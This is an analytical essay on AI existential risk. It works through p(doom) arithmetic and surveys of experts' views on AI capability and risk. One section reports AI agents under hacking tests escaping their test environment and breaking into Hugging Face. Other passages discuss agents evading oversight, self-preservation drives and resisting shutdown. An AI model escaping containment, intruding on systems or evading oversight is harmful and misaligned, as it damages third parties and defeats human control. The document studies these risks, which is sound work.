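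People also mean different things by "goals". A system may not need a mind to be dangerous, so the TechCentral.ie columnist's point that an LLM has none doesn't settle whether LLMs are dangerous. It may be enough that the system keeps choosing actions that bring some outcome closer, and tries another way when something blocks it.

Newport's description of an LLM agent shows how easily a developer can build this. An ordinary computer program sends the LLM a goal and a description of the current situation, and prompts it for the next step. The program carries out the LLM's answer, records the result and prompts it again. The LLM may have no goals of its own, but the agent pursues the goal a person gave it for as long as the program runs. Newport thinks such agents can be far from superintelligent and still become hazardous when developers give them hacking tools, remove the LLM's guardrails,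 drop most of the limits on what the program will execute, and leave them unsupervised for days.

The goals people give an AI are usually harmless in themselves. Pessimists expect trouble anyway, because extra resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. They think an AI might evade oversight without any malice, because doing so was useful, and they call this kind of failure misalignment. To rule it out, a sceptic has to show that agents built on LLMs will not use harmful means, or that people will stop them in time. Showing that LLMs have no wishes is not enough. Fraser asks for evidence about what such systems would pursue, which seems more useful than asking whether they have minds.

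### The arithmetic of p(doom)

We can write the whole argument as a sum:

P(doom by some date) = P(capable AI by then) × P(catastrophe, given capable AI) + P(catastrophe by routes that need no such AI)

Here "capable AI" means AI with general abilities at least equal to people's, and the last term counts only catastrophes not counted in the first. Each assumption in the argument affects a different part of the sum. If AI will lack general ability, the first factor is small. If it will lack goals, the second factor is smaller but not zero, because people could still misuse a capable AI. If a catastrophe requires both ability and goals, the last term is zero.

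We can leave out the last term for now. If someone gives capable AI a 90% chance of arriving by a certain date, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, their p(doom) is 18%. A capability sceptic who agrees about the 20% but gives capable AI only a 10% chance of arriving by then has a p(doom) of 2%. Doubt about capability alone has cut the estimate to a ninth.

A third person might also give capable AI a 90% chance but think that, if built, it is only 1% likely to end in catastrophe. Their p(doom) is 0.9%, less than half the capability sceptic's. This person is more sceptical about risk than the capability sceptic, despite expecting capable AI. If enough of the people who expect capable AI also trust developers to control it, a survey could find no correlation between the two kinds of doubt, or even a negative one, although the logic of the first comparison is sound.

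The date matters as much as the factors. Suppose two people agree that capable AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives. One thinks it has a 1% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't already, and the other thinks 20%. If a is the yearly chance, the chance of arrival within n years is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

| Period | Chance of arrival at 1% a year | Resulting risk | Chance of arrival at 20% a year | Resulting risk |
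|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years, to 2030 | 3.9% | 0.8% | 59.0% | 11.8% |
| 10 years, to 2036 | 9.6% | 1.9% | 89.3% | 17.9% |
| 74 years, to 2100 | 52.5% | 10.5% | nearly 100% | 20.0% |

Over four years, the second person's risk is 15 times the first person's. Over 74 years it is less than twice as large, because the first person's estimate of the chance that capable AI will have arrived keeps growing, while the second person's can hardly rise further. Only someone who thinks capable AI will never arrive can keep this part of the risk near zero indefinitely.

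Doubt about LLMs is therefore a good answer to Coxon, who was talking about the end of this decade, but a much weaker one to someone worried about this century as a whole. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports that Marcus disagreed with Coxon about timing but found Coxon's account of the thinking inside the AI companies plausible.

These figures are all illustrative. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is between 10% and 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess". The calculation can show how a person's beliefs fit together, but not which inputs are right. It also treats the 20% as fixed, although the danger of capable AI may well depend on when it arrives and how it works.

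### Catastrophe without capable AI

The last term sets a minimum for p(doom). If it is 1%, the capability sceptic's 2% becomes 3%, and a person who is certain that capable AI will never exist still has a p(doom) of 1%. Whether the minimum is that high depends mainly on the risk that people will use limited AI as a weapon or give an unreliable system too much authority.

An AI doesn't need its own goal to be misused, because the attacker supplies one. It doesn't need general ability either, since a program that helped design pathogens could be extremely dangerous even if it were useless at everything else. According to Gulf News, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, judged that AI could transform the design of synthetic pathogens. They also described a scenario in which people, not an autonomous AI, oversaw and carried out an attack with new pathogens on several places at once.

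Misuse still requires some ability, because the AI has to help attackers more than existing tools do. Ball suspects that using AI to build bioweapons could be hard in practice. Even a terrible attack would also fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is less concerned about extinction than about people who use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others. A permanent worldwide tyranny might count as existential, but most oppression and killing would not. Neither would the present harms that Ball lists, such as lost jobs, disinformation and the energy used by data centres. These harms may deserve more attention than extinction does, but they add almost nothing to p(doom).

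The second possibility is that people trust an unreliable system. One researcher quoted in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* was worried about how people deploy "way more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit, not about a rogue superintelligence. Nuclear weapons are probably the worst case. RAND's researchers concluded that AI could not cause their use at present because of strict safeguards. They warned that this could change if governments used AI models in the decisions that lead to a launch, or if a model gained unauthorised access.

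Here, doubt about AI's ability is a reason to be more alarmed. An AI adviser that handled ten alerts a day and misread one in 10,000 would have about a 31% chance of misreading at least one within a year. Officers might catch the mistake, and a nuclear war might not end humanity. But anyone who believes that LLMs don't understand what they read should find the arrangement more frightening than someone who trusts them would. Bender and Koller's octopus likewise fails the stranded islander because it doesn't understand bears, which matters to her only because she relies on it.

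Capability sceptics can reply that their scepticism reduces this danger, because people who know how limited AI is will not put it in charge of missiles. But the people who control the missiles may not listen to the sceptics. Even a general who accepts every criticism of LLMs may automate, for fear that a rival's automated system will react faster.

### The Hugging Face break-in

A system that only imitates can also do harm by imitating the wrong thing. LLMs train on text that includes accounts of fraud and computer break-ins, and many stories about machines that turn on their makers. If a model merely continues familiar patterns, it will sometimes continue these, and when a developer has connected it to tools, its output can include actions as well as text.

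In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Mesazhi, some people called the break-in a wake-up call for the industry, and it prompted demands for more independent checks on new models. Axios notes that recent cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously resemble the rogue AI that some people fear could lead to doomsday. The break-in also fits a warning from leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, reported by The Washington Times (2026), that AI companies may be losing control of autonomous systems.

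Sceptics thought the same event showed a less impressive machine. The TechCentral.ie columnist considered the AI a simulation of thought that copied hacker games and succeeded because computer security is so bad. The columnist also asked why there was no air gap, a physical separation between the test machines and other networks. Newport blames OpenAI. He says it took a common kind of software, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released many copies with poor containment because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test. He expects more "cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from such behaviour.

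These readings are more compatible than they look. If the agents were imitating hackers, that would explain the attack, but Hugging Face would have been no safer. The cause does affect what to expect next. If the agents copied a familiar script, they should sometimes hack even when it doesn't help them reach their goal, and they should struggle when the useful step resembles nothing in their training data. If they broke in to get a better result, they should stop when hacking no longer helps, and find unfamiliar ways around new obstacles. Researchers could test this by giving agents some tasks in which hacking is pointless, and others in which the helpful but forbidden step does not appear in any story.

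Imitation would also limit the harm an AI could do. Nobody has ever wiped out humanity, so there is no successful example to copy, and a strict imitator could do little beyond what people have already done or described in workable detail. This is probably the best point in favour of the four-step argument, but it holds only if the imitation is strict. A system that can combine known techniques into a new proof might be able to devise a new attack in the same way.

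To support his emphasis on the set-up, Newport says that OpenAI examined tens of millions of records of ordinary coding agents at work and found no high-severity incidents. OpenAI was checking its own product and presumably decided what counted as severe, but the contrast with July still suggests that the tools, permissions and lack of supervision mattered at least as much as the model did.

That is reassuring only if developers choose safer set-ups, and the sceptics' own explanations give reasons to doubt that they will. The TechCentral.ie columnist says appalling security is routine throughout industry, and Newport thinks the leading companies' commitment to superintelligence makes them incapable of reform. If they are right, a more capable AI would also be handled carelessly and poorly contained. That should raise the chance of catastrophe given capable AI, even for someone who thinks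 the July agents were only copying hackers. Newport's p(doom) can still be low, because he thinks these companies cannot build capable AI in the first place.

The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction than about carelessness. Breaking into a company is far easier than holding power while everyone on Earth resists. According to Axios, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown before a doomsday was possible. The attack doesn't refute Fraser either, since the agents largely disregarded limits but showed no sign of trying to kill anyone.

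### If LLMs are a dead end

Someone who thinks that LLMs will never become capable AI may still expect another method to produce it. For that person, the chance of catastrophe given capable AI depends on a system that nobody has built. Doubts about LLMs do not show whether that system would be easier or harder to align, that is, to give aims that people would endorse.

A machine that learned mainly by trial and error could well be harder to make safe than an LLM. Much of today's safety work relies on the fact that LLMs use language. Researchers can read the reasoning that a model writes down, and developers can train it on people's written judgements. LLMs also learn a great deal about what people value from their training text. A machine that learned mainly by trial and error might have none of these advantages, and researchers might have spent decades preparing for the wrong kind of AI.

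But a new method could also make alignment easier. Designers might be able to state an AI's aims explicitly instead of hoping that training produces the right ones. LeCun is betting on something like this when he says he is confident that he knows, in outline, how to build a subservient human-level AI. If human-level AI took longer to arrive, people would also have more time to learn from failures like the one in July, provided that they used it.

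These possibilities can outweigh a large change in someone's view of LLMs. A person who gives capable AI a 10% chance of arriving has a p(doom) of 0.5% if the new method makes catastrophe 5% likely, and 5% if it makes catastrophe 50% likely. Someone who loses faith in LLMs might also halve their estimate that capable AI will arrive, from 90% to 45%. But if they conclude that whatever replaces LLMs will be twice as dangerous, with a 40% chance of catastrophe instead of 20%, their p(doom) is still 18%.

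Newport points out that many impressive AI systems owe very little to LLMs, including those that win games, predict protein structures and drive cars. He offers them as proof that AI can advance without frightening anyone. But each does one kind of job, so their good record is not much evidence about how a general AI built by similar methods would behave.

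## Do experts who doubt AI's abilities rate the risk lower?

Two surveys measured experts' views of both AI's abilities and its risks. Field's had 111 respondents, and *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The results suggest that experts who doubt AI's abilities also tend to doubt its risks, but only weakly. Many experts who doubt that current methods will lead to AGI still take the possibility of catastrophe seriously.

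Neither survey asked whether LLMs only match patterns. The closest statement in Field's survey was that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI. Michael and colleagues came a little closer by asking whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language. Someone who believes the pattern-matching claim would probably reject both statements, but so might someone who doesn't, such as a researcher who thinks that LLMs reason but will never have a good enough memory.

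### Nine statements from interviews

Field took the survey's statements from earlier interviews. In March 2022 the researcher Vael Gates presented about 100 AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk and asked for their views. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the LLM Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments, and rewrote the top nine as statements. Survey respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

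The statements are a rough guide to what researchers were saying before ChatGPT came out. Only two concern how capable AI is or will soon be. The others are about AI's goals, control over it, its moral status, the size of the risk and the value of safety work. None of the statements is about pattern matching, although interviewees may have raised it as a reason why existing methods would fail. Field doesn't report how many people made each objection, so we can't tell which was most common.

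The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement, and the average rating in three professional groups.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients, whose welfare matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
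| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

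Only 27% of respondents agreed that existing methods can produce AGI under Field's demanding definition, while the other 73% disagreed or were neutral. Yet 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 50% of respondents (73 + 77 − 100) didn't agree that existing methods can produce AGI but still thought researchers should be concerned. That is at least two thirds of those who didn't agree.

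Agreeing that researchers should be concerned doesn't imply a high p(doom). Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could easily agree, and a catastrophe need not be existential. By the same arithmetic, at least 20% of respondents agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. These views are consistent, and together they are close to Marcus's position.

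At least 30% of respondents neither endorsed existing methods nor agreed that the risks are overstated, though some of them were neutral on one or both statements. So doubt about current methods doesn't reliably go with scepticism about the risks. But these totals can't show whether the doubters are more sceptical about risk than other respondents.

The statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about is a poor measure of capability scepticism, because it combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities. A researcher who expects AGI in 2035 might reject the statement because that is soon, but so might one who expects it in 2080 and thinks preparing for it will take decades. Field describes this statement as highly correlated with other beliefs, which is unsurprising because anyone who agrees that AGI isn't worth worrying about is already close to saying that its risks are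 overstated.

### Tools and agents

Field found that respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. People with the tool view tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People with the agent view expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

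The clusters are partly a product of the questions. Some statements are near-opposites, so respondents who agree with one and reject the other are giving much the same answer twice. For example, the statement that AIs will be tools without goals or drives nearly contradicts the statement that they will develop drives. The "overstated" and "should be concerned" statements also favor opposite views, though a person can consistently accept both.

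Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool were also less worried about catastrophe. This link is more informative, because someone who thinks AI will lack goals can still worry about misuse. People who hold the tool view doubt that AI will have its own motives or escape human control, but they can still expect it to be extremely capable.

The answers to Field's question about when people should build AGI, which ranged from "never" to "as fast as possible", support this reading. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the claim that we can always turn AI off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who said "never". Respondents with the tool view also tended to want AGI sooner. People who want AGI soon presumably think it can be built, so many of these respondents were probably relaxed about it because they trusted people to control it.

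The network does not include the statement about existing paradigms. Field chose the statements with the strongest correlations, which suggests that views of current methods were less closely tied to views of risk than beliefs about goals and control were. But a statement's absence doesn't prove that its correlations were weak, because the network also leaves out the statement that AGI is too far away, which Field calls highly correlated with other beliefs. The paper doesn't give the correlation between doubting existing paradigms and thinking that the risks are overstated, which would best answer the question.

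### Seven safety researchers

The averages for the professional groups are a partial substitute. Safety researchers had the most confidence in existing paradigms (3.57) and were the least inclined to call the risks overstated (1.57). Industry respondents had the least confidence (2.29) and were the most inclined to do so (3.57), with academics between them on both. We would expect this order if the two kinds of scepticism went together.

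However, the safety group almost certainly had only seven respondents, because each of its nine averages matches a whole number divided by seven, rounded to two decimal places (1.86 is 13/7 and 3.57 is 25/7). The same check gives 14 people in industry and 55 academics. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship in which Field carried out the survey.

We can estimate how much these seven people affect the pooled results. Suppose that confidence in existing paradigms and risk scepticism were completely unrelated, both among the safety researchers and among the other 69 people. The difference between the two groups would still produce a correlation of roughly

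r = p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂ / (s₁ × s₂)

Here p is the safety researchers' share of the sample (7/76), d₁ and d₂ are the gaps between their averages and everyone else's, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the answers. The gaps are 1.19 and −1.76 and the standard deviations are 1.18 and 1.19, so r is about −0.13. The seven safety researchers alone could therefore account for about half of a correlation of −0.25, but not all of it.

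Among the other respondents, the pattern is inconsistent. People in industry were slightly less confident than academics that existing methods can produce AGI and more inclined to call the risks overstated, which is consistent with the two kinds of doubt going together. But they were also less inclined to say that AGI is too far away to worry about, which does not fit that pattern. Only 14 respondents were from industry, so these differences are too small to be strong evidence either way.

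Whether to leave out the safety researchers depends on the question. They are experts, so their answers count towards what experts believe. But they may have absorbed both confidence in current methods and concern about risk from the same colleagues, in which case their answers are weak evidence about whether one belief leads to the other. Looking at the groups separately gives a better picture of how the typical machine-learning researcher connects the two.

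On average, safety researchers were only slightly more likely than academics to expect self-preservation drives to emerge (3.71 against 3.35), but far more doubtful that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI (1.29 against 2.93). Many academics seem to accept that an advanced AI might develop such drives, but expect people to be able to stop it.

### Does scepticism come from not knowing the arguments?

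Field proposes another explanation for risk scepticism: many experts don't know the arguments. Survey respondents reported how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The safety concepts included instrumental convergence, the idea that survival and resources help with almost any goal, and scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that become more capable than people.

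Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 58% said the same of scalable oversight. People who knew instrumental convergence better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

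The safety researchers contribute to these gaps too. About 26 people knew the term "scalable oversight" at least fairly well, and about four of them agreed with the off-switch statement. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed with it, since even one agreement would have raised their average above 1.29. If all seven knew the term, as they probably did, about four of the other 19 agreed, or 21%. That is still well below 41%, but 19 people is a very small sample.

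It's also unclear whether familiarity leads to concern or concern leads to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. The correlation of −0.23 is modest and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most didn't know the standard term for the argument that they will.

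The respondents' ignorance is less striking because many were also unfamiliar with concepts in their own subject. Of all respondents, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in machine-learning theory, and 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, another established topic. Specialists often don't know terms from outside their speciality. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with the machine-learning concepts, so a risk sceptic could reverse Field's explanation and say that the worried experts know less about how AI works.

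The survey's reading experiment offers a small test. If ignorance of the arguments caused risk scepticism, reading a good statement of them should reduce it. The four texts, which Field assigned at random, were:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell on the problem of aligning AI
- Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*
- a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner
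- for comparison, a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the alarming texts raised concern little more than the *WIRED* article did. Russell's excerpt got the best reception. This fits Gates's finding from the interviews that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by people in their own field to philosophical arguments.

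Field takes the result as a sign that the two worldviews are robust. The result is also weak evidence against the explanation from ignorance, because reading the arguments barely changed people's views. But the excerpts took less than five minutes to read, and few people change their minds about existential risk that quickly. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

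### In the experts' own words

Some respondents' comments also show how they connect the two doubts. Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI and printed ten of the answers, three of which mention the limits of current methods.

One respondent answered only that the current approach doesn't lead to general AI at all, so doubt about capability was the whole reason for doubt about risk. Another said that current LLMs lack the reasoning needed to produce new knowledge and also have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Lack of ability and lack of motive are separate reasons for calm, so anyone who accepts both would have to abandon both before worrying much about a rogue AI.

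The respondent with the broadest doubt about current methods thought that neural networks, including LLMs, could never produce AGI. This person still saw a danger, because people could certainly use AI tools where they don't belong, such as in direct control of a vehicle. The danger described is crashes caused by trusting a weak system, which is far less severe than human extinction, so the comment doesn't show that this respondent had a high p(doom).

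Another respondent thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about LLMs. If that is right, many sceptics and pessimists are talking about different kinds of AI.

The comments on the readings show the effect of capability doubt more directly. Two of the four that Field printed object to extrapolation. One respondent compared the reading to the old prediction that computers would match human intelligence once they had as many transistors as the brain has neurons. The other pointed out that following Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, for long enough would lead to impossibly small transistors. Both rejected an argument about danger because they didn't believe its forecast of AI's abilities. Field selected all these comments, so they illustrate ways of reasoning but don't show how common each one is.

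### Language researchers before ChatGPT

Michael and colleagues ran their survey in May and June 2022, so its value now is mainly historical. They analysed answers from 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the main NLP venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each statement. They could also decline to take a side, and the percentages exclude those who did.

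On the abilities of AI, opinion depended heavily on the claim:

- 17% agreed that existing techniques, with all the data and computing power that could exist this century, would solve practically any important problem in NLP.
- 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.
- 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI.

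On risk, 36% of respondents agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Such a catastrophe might not be existential, and "plausible" isn't a probability, but the statement covers more than ordinary accidents. Some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been less extreme. Others objected that AI doesn't make decisions, because people choose its data and its uses. They might reject the statement and still expect people to cause a catastrophe with AI.

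The statement about understanding comes from the debate that Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment made famous. Michael and colleagues let respondents define "understand" for themselves, so a respondent could deny understanding on philosophical grounds like Searle's without doubting the models' capability. Most respondents don't seem to have answered that way. Belief that text-only models could understand language correlated at 0.42 with belief in progress towards AGI, one of the strongest correlations between statements from different parts of the survey. If the answers to both followed a bell curve, about 64 respondents in 100 would fall on the same side of both questions. So denying understanding often went with doubt about capability, but the two were far from identical.

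The researchers found a clear link between seeing recent progress towards AGI and considering it a priority. Among respondents who agreed that understanding AGI's potential development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, 74% saw such progress, compared with 37% of the rest. But agreeing with the statement isn't the same as thinking AGI dangerous, because the statement mentions benefits as well as risks. Someone who disagreed might also think AGI dangerous but leave it to researchers in other fields. The link also had many exceptions, as about 15% of all respondents called AGI a priority without seeing recent progress towards it, and about 16% saw progress without calling it a priority.

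The most relevant correlation is between respondents' answers on understanding and on catastrophe. Michael and colleagues show it only as a coloured square in a chart, without a number. But they list the 20 strongest correlations between statements from different parts of the survey, and this one isn't among them. The weakest on the list is 0.28, so this one can't be much stronger than that, whether positive or negative. Even at 0.28, only about 59 respondents in 100 would fall on the same side of both questions.

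Correlations with belief in progress aren't enough to fill the gap. Belief in understanding correlates with belief in progress at 0.42, and Michael and colleagues report that belief in progress correlates positively with finding catastrophe plausible, although they don't say how strongly. If that second correlation were 0.3, and progress were the only thing connecting understanding with catastrophe, we would expect those two to correlate at 0.42 × 0.3, or about 0.13. But other connections could strengthen the link or cancel it out, and the survey suggests one that might cancel it.

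### Distrust may pull the other way

People who distrust a technology may rate it as both less capable and more dangerous. Michael and colleagues used principal component analysis to find sets of answers that varied together, and named one set "Deep Learning Pessimism". Respondents who scored high on it tended to think that much research on explaining and interpreting models was on the wrong track, that most NLP research was scientifically dubious, and that the field's future impact would not be good. They also tended to find an AI catastrophe plausible.

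This pattern accounts for only 5.2% of the variation in respondents' answers and backgrounds, and a low opinion of AI research is not quite the same as doubt about AI's abilities. Still, the pattern conflicts with the idea that critics of AI research are generally unworried about AI. The belief that AI can understand language belonged mainly to a different pattern, "Scaling Maximalism", and the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe was not among that pattern's strongest elements.

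Respondents' views of the field's overall impact fit the same explanation. Catastrophe was plausible to 32% of those who expected NLP research to do more good than harm in future, compared with 60% of those who didn't. Optimism about the technology's effects seems to have made people less worried about catastrophe, whatever they thought of its abilities.

Women in the survey were more sceptical than men about the models' abilities, with 37% agreeing that text-only models could understand language, compared with 58% of men. But women were less sceptical about the risk, with 46% finding an AI catastrophe plausible, compared with 36% of all respondents. Michael and colleagues suggest that women and members of under-represented minorities may doubt people's ability to manage dangerous technology because of the harm it has already done to these groups. The survey results show that a group can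 be unusually doubtful about AI's abilities without being less worried about its risk, though they don't show that the same individuals held both views.

If this explanation is right, some researchers in 2022 were less worried because they thought AI was weak, while others distrusted AI or the people who build it, which made them both more worried and less impressed. These two effects could offset each other and produce a correlation near zero. Separating them would require the individual answers and, preferably, a direct question about trust.

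### How much overlap the totals prove

Even without individual answers, we can calculate the minimum and maximum share of respondents who held both of two views. If 83% rejected the claim about scaling and 36% found catastrophe plausible, the shares add up to 119%, so at least 19% must have done both. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller share, 36%. The table gives these limits for three doubts about AI's abilities, along with the overlap we would expect if each doubt were unrelated to views on catastrophe.

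| Doubt about AI's abilities | Share with this doubt | Smallest share who also find catastrophe plausible | Share if the views are unrelated | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques will not be enough | 83% | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Recent models are not significant steps towards AGI | 43% | 0% | 15% | 36% |
| A text-only model could not understand language | 49% | 0% | 18% | 36% |

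Of the 36% of respondents who found catastrophe plausible, more than half must also have doubted that scaling would be enough. Many respondents therefore held both views, at least 19% of the total and at most 36%. These figures don't show whether doubters were less worried than others, because the overlap we would expect if the two views were unrelated falls within that range.

The guaranteed overlap of 19% also depends on everyone having taken a side on both questions. If 5% had declined to answer each question, the overlap would fall to about 13% of all respondents, and if 10% had declined, it would fall to about 7%.

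Doubting that scaling will be enough is also a very mild kind of scepticism about AI's capabilities. The statement was so sweeping that a person could reject it and still expect rapid progress from better algorithms. By the same arithmetic, at least 40% of respondents rejected the claim about scaling but thought that recent models were significant steps towards AGI.

The totals don't show whether people who think a text-only model could never understand language, the doubt closest to the pattern-matching claim, rate the risk lower. It is possible that none of them found catastrophe plausible, or that everyone who found it plausible shared their doubt.

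## How well do surveys measure these beliefs?

A correlation between two beliefs is reliable only if the survey questions measure both beliefs well. Small changes in wording can double an estimate of existential risk or move the expected arrival of human-level AI by decades. The results also depend on who agrees to take part, and on whether researchers ask how likely a disaster is or how worried people are about it.

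### Three questions about extinction

The best-known estimates of p(doom) come from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2025. They invited everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues, and offered them $50 to take part. Of 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. Each got one of three questions about extinction, picked at random.

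| The respondent gave the probability that... | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| people's inability to control future advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances cause this within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

On the general wording, the mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. If ten people answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.3%, with the two highest answers accounting for about three quarters of the mean. Neither figure describes a typical opinion very well, since four of these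 ten people answered 10% or more and two answered zero.

The lopsided answers also make the correlation between raw percentages and views on capability depend heavily on the few people who answered 50% or more. The difference between 3% and one in a million barely affects the result, although it separates Marcus from a thorough risk sceptic. A rank correlation would avoid this because it uses only the order of the answers.

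The three sets of answers are also inconsistent with one another. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet respondents gave it a higher probability, and the gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Naming a particular route to disaster seems to make the disaster easier to imagine. Adding a limit of 100 years left the median unchanged. Either most respondents think that nearly all the danger falls within a century, or they pay little attention to dates. The second possibility would be a problem for research on capability scepticism, because doubt about current methods should lower respondents' estimates of the risk much more over ten years than over a hundred.

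Another inconsistency appears in a question about very capable AI. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The worst category, with human extinction as its example, got a mean of 9%. We would expect a mean above the other question's 16.2%, because this question assumes very capable AI and its worst category is broader than extinction. The most likely explanation is the format, since people who must divide 100% among five outcomes leave less for each. We therefore can't compare the two questions to estimate how much of researchers' calm comes from doubting that such AI will arrive.

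Questions about capability are at least as sensitive to wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would be feasible by 2047. When the researchers asked other respondents about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, although an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. The answer format also mattered. People who named the year by which the chance would reach 50% put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

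If a new wording shifted everybody's answer by the same amount, the correlation between capability doubt and risk doubt would not change. But if people interpret a question differently, or answer more or less at random, the correlation shrinks:

measured r = true r × √(reliability of the first answer × reliability of the second)

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences of opinion. If two questions each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 between the beliefs they measure shows up as 0.25. The weak correlations in surveys of experts could therefore be fairly strong ones that poor questions have understated. We don't know how reliable the answers are, and finding out would mean asking the same people again.

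### Who refuses to answer

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take its survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them were asked from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to being asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

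Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That seems right, even if the answers are poor forecasts. Dietterich's objection to the assumption is also weaker than it sounds, because a person can say what would follow if such a machine existed without believing that one will exist, and the three extinction questions didn't include the assumption. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because one respondent may be thinking of a rogue superintelligence and another of a war that AI helped to start.

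Refusals like Dietterich's could still distort the measured link between the two doubts. If the people who refuse tend to doubt both AGI and the risk, the survey loses many of its clearest examples of the two going together, and the correlation will look weaker than it is. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that few people refuse for such reasons. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. When AI Impacts later gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part, only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

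People worried about AI may also be more likely to answer surveys about it. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, about 40% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on extinction or something similarly bad. In a comment on the paper, the safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the possibility that worried people were three times as likely to take part, in which case the true share would be only about 20%. AI Impacts has a good defense of its headline median of 5%. The median was the same among respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, and they are unlikely to have answered out of fear of them. But even if the median is right, the survey could still misstate the correlation between doubt about AI's capabilities and doubt about its existential risk.

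### Five per cent or one in 15 million

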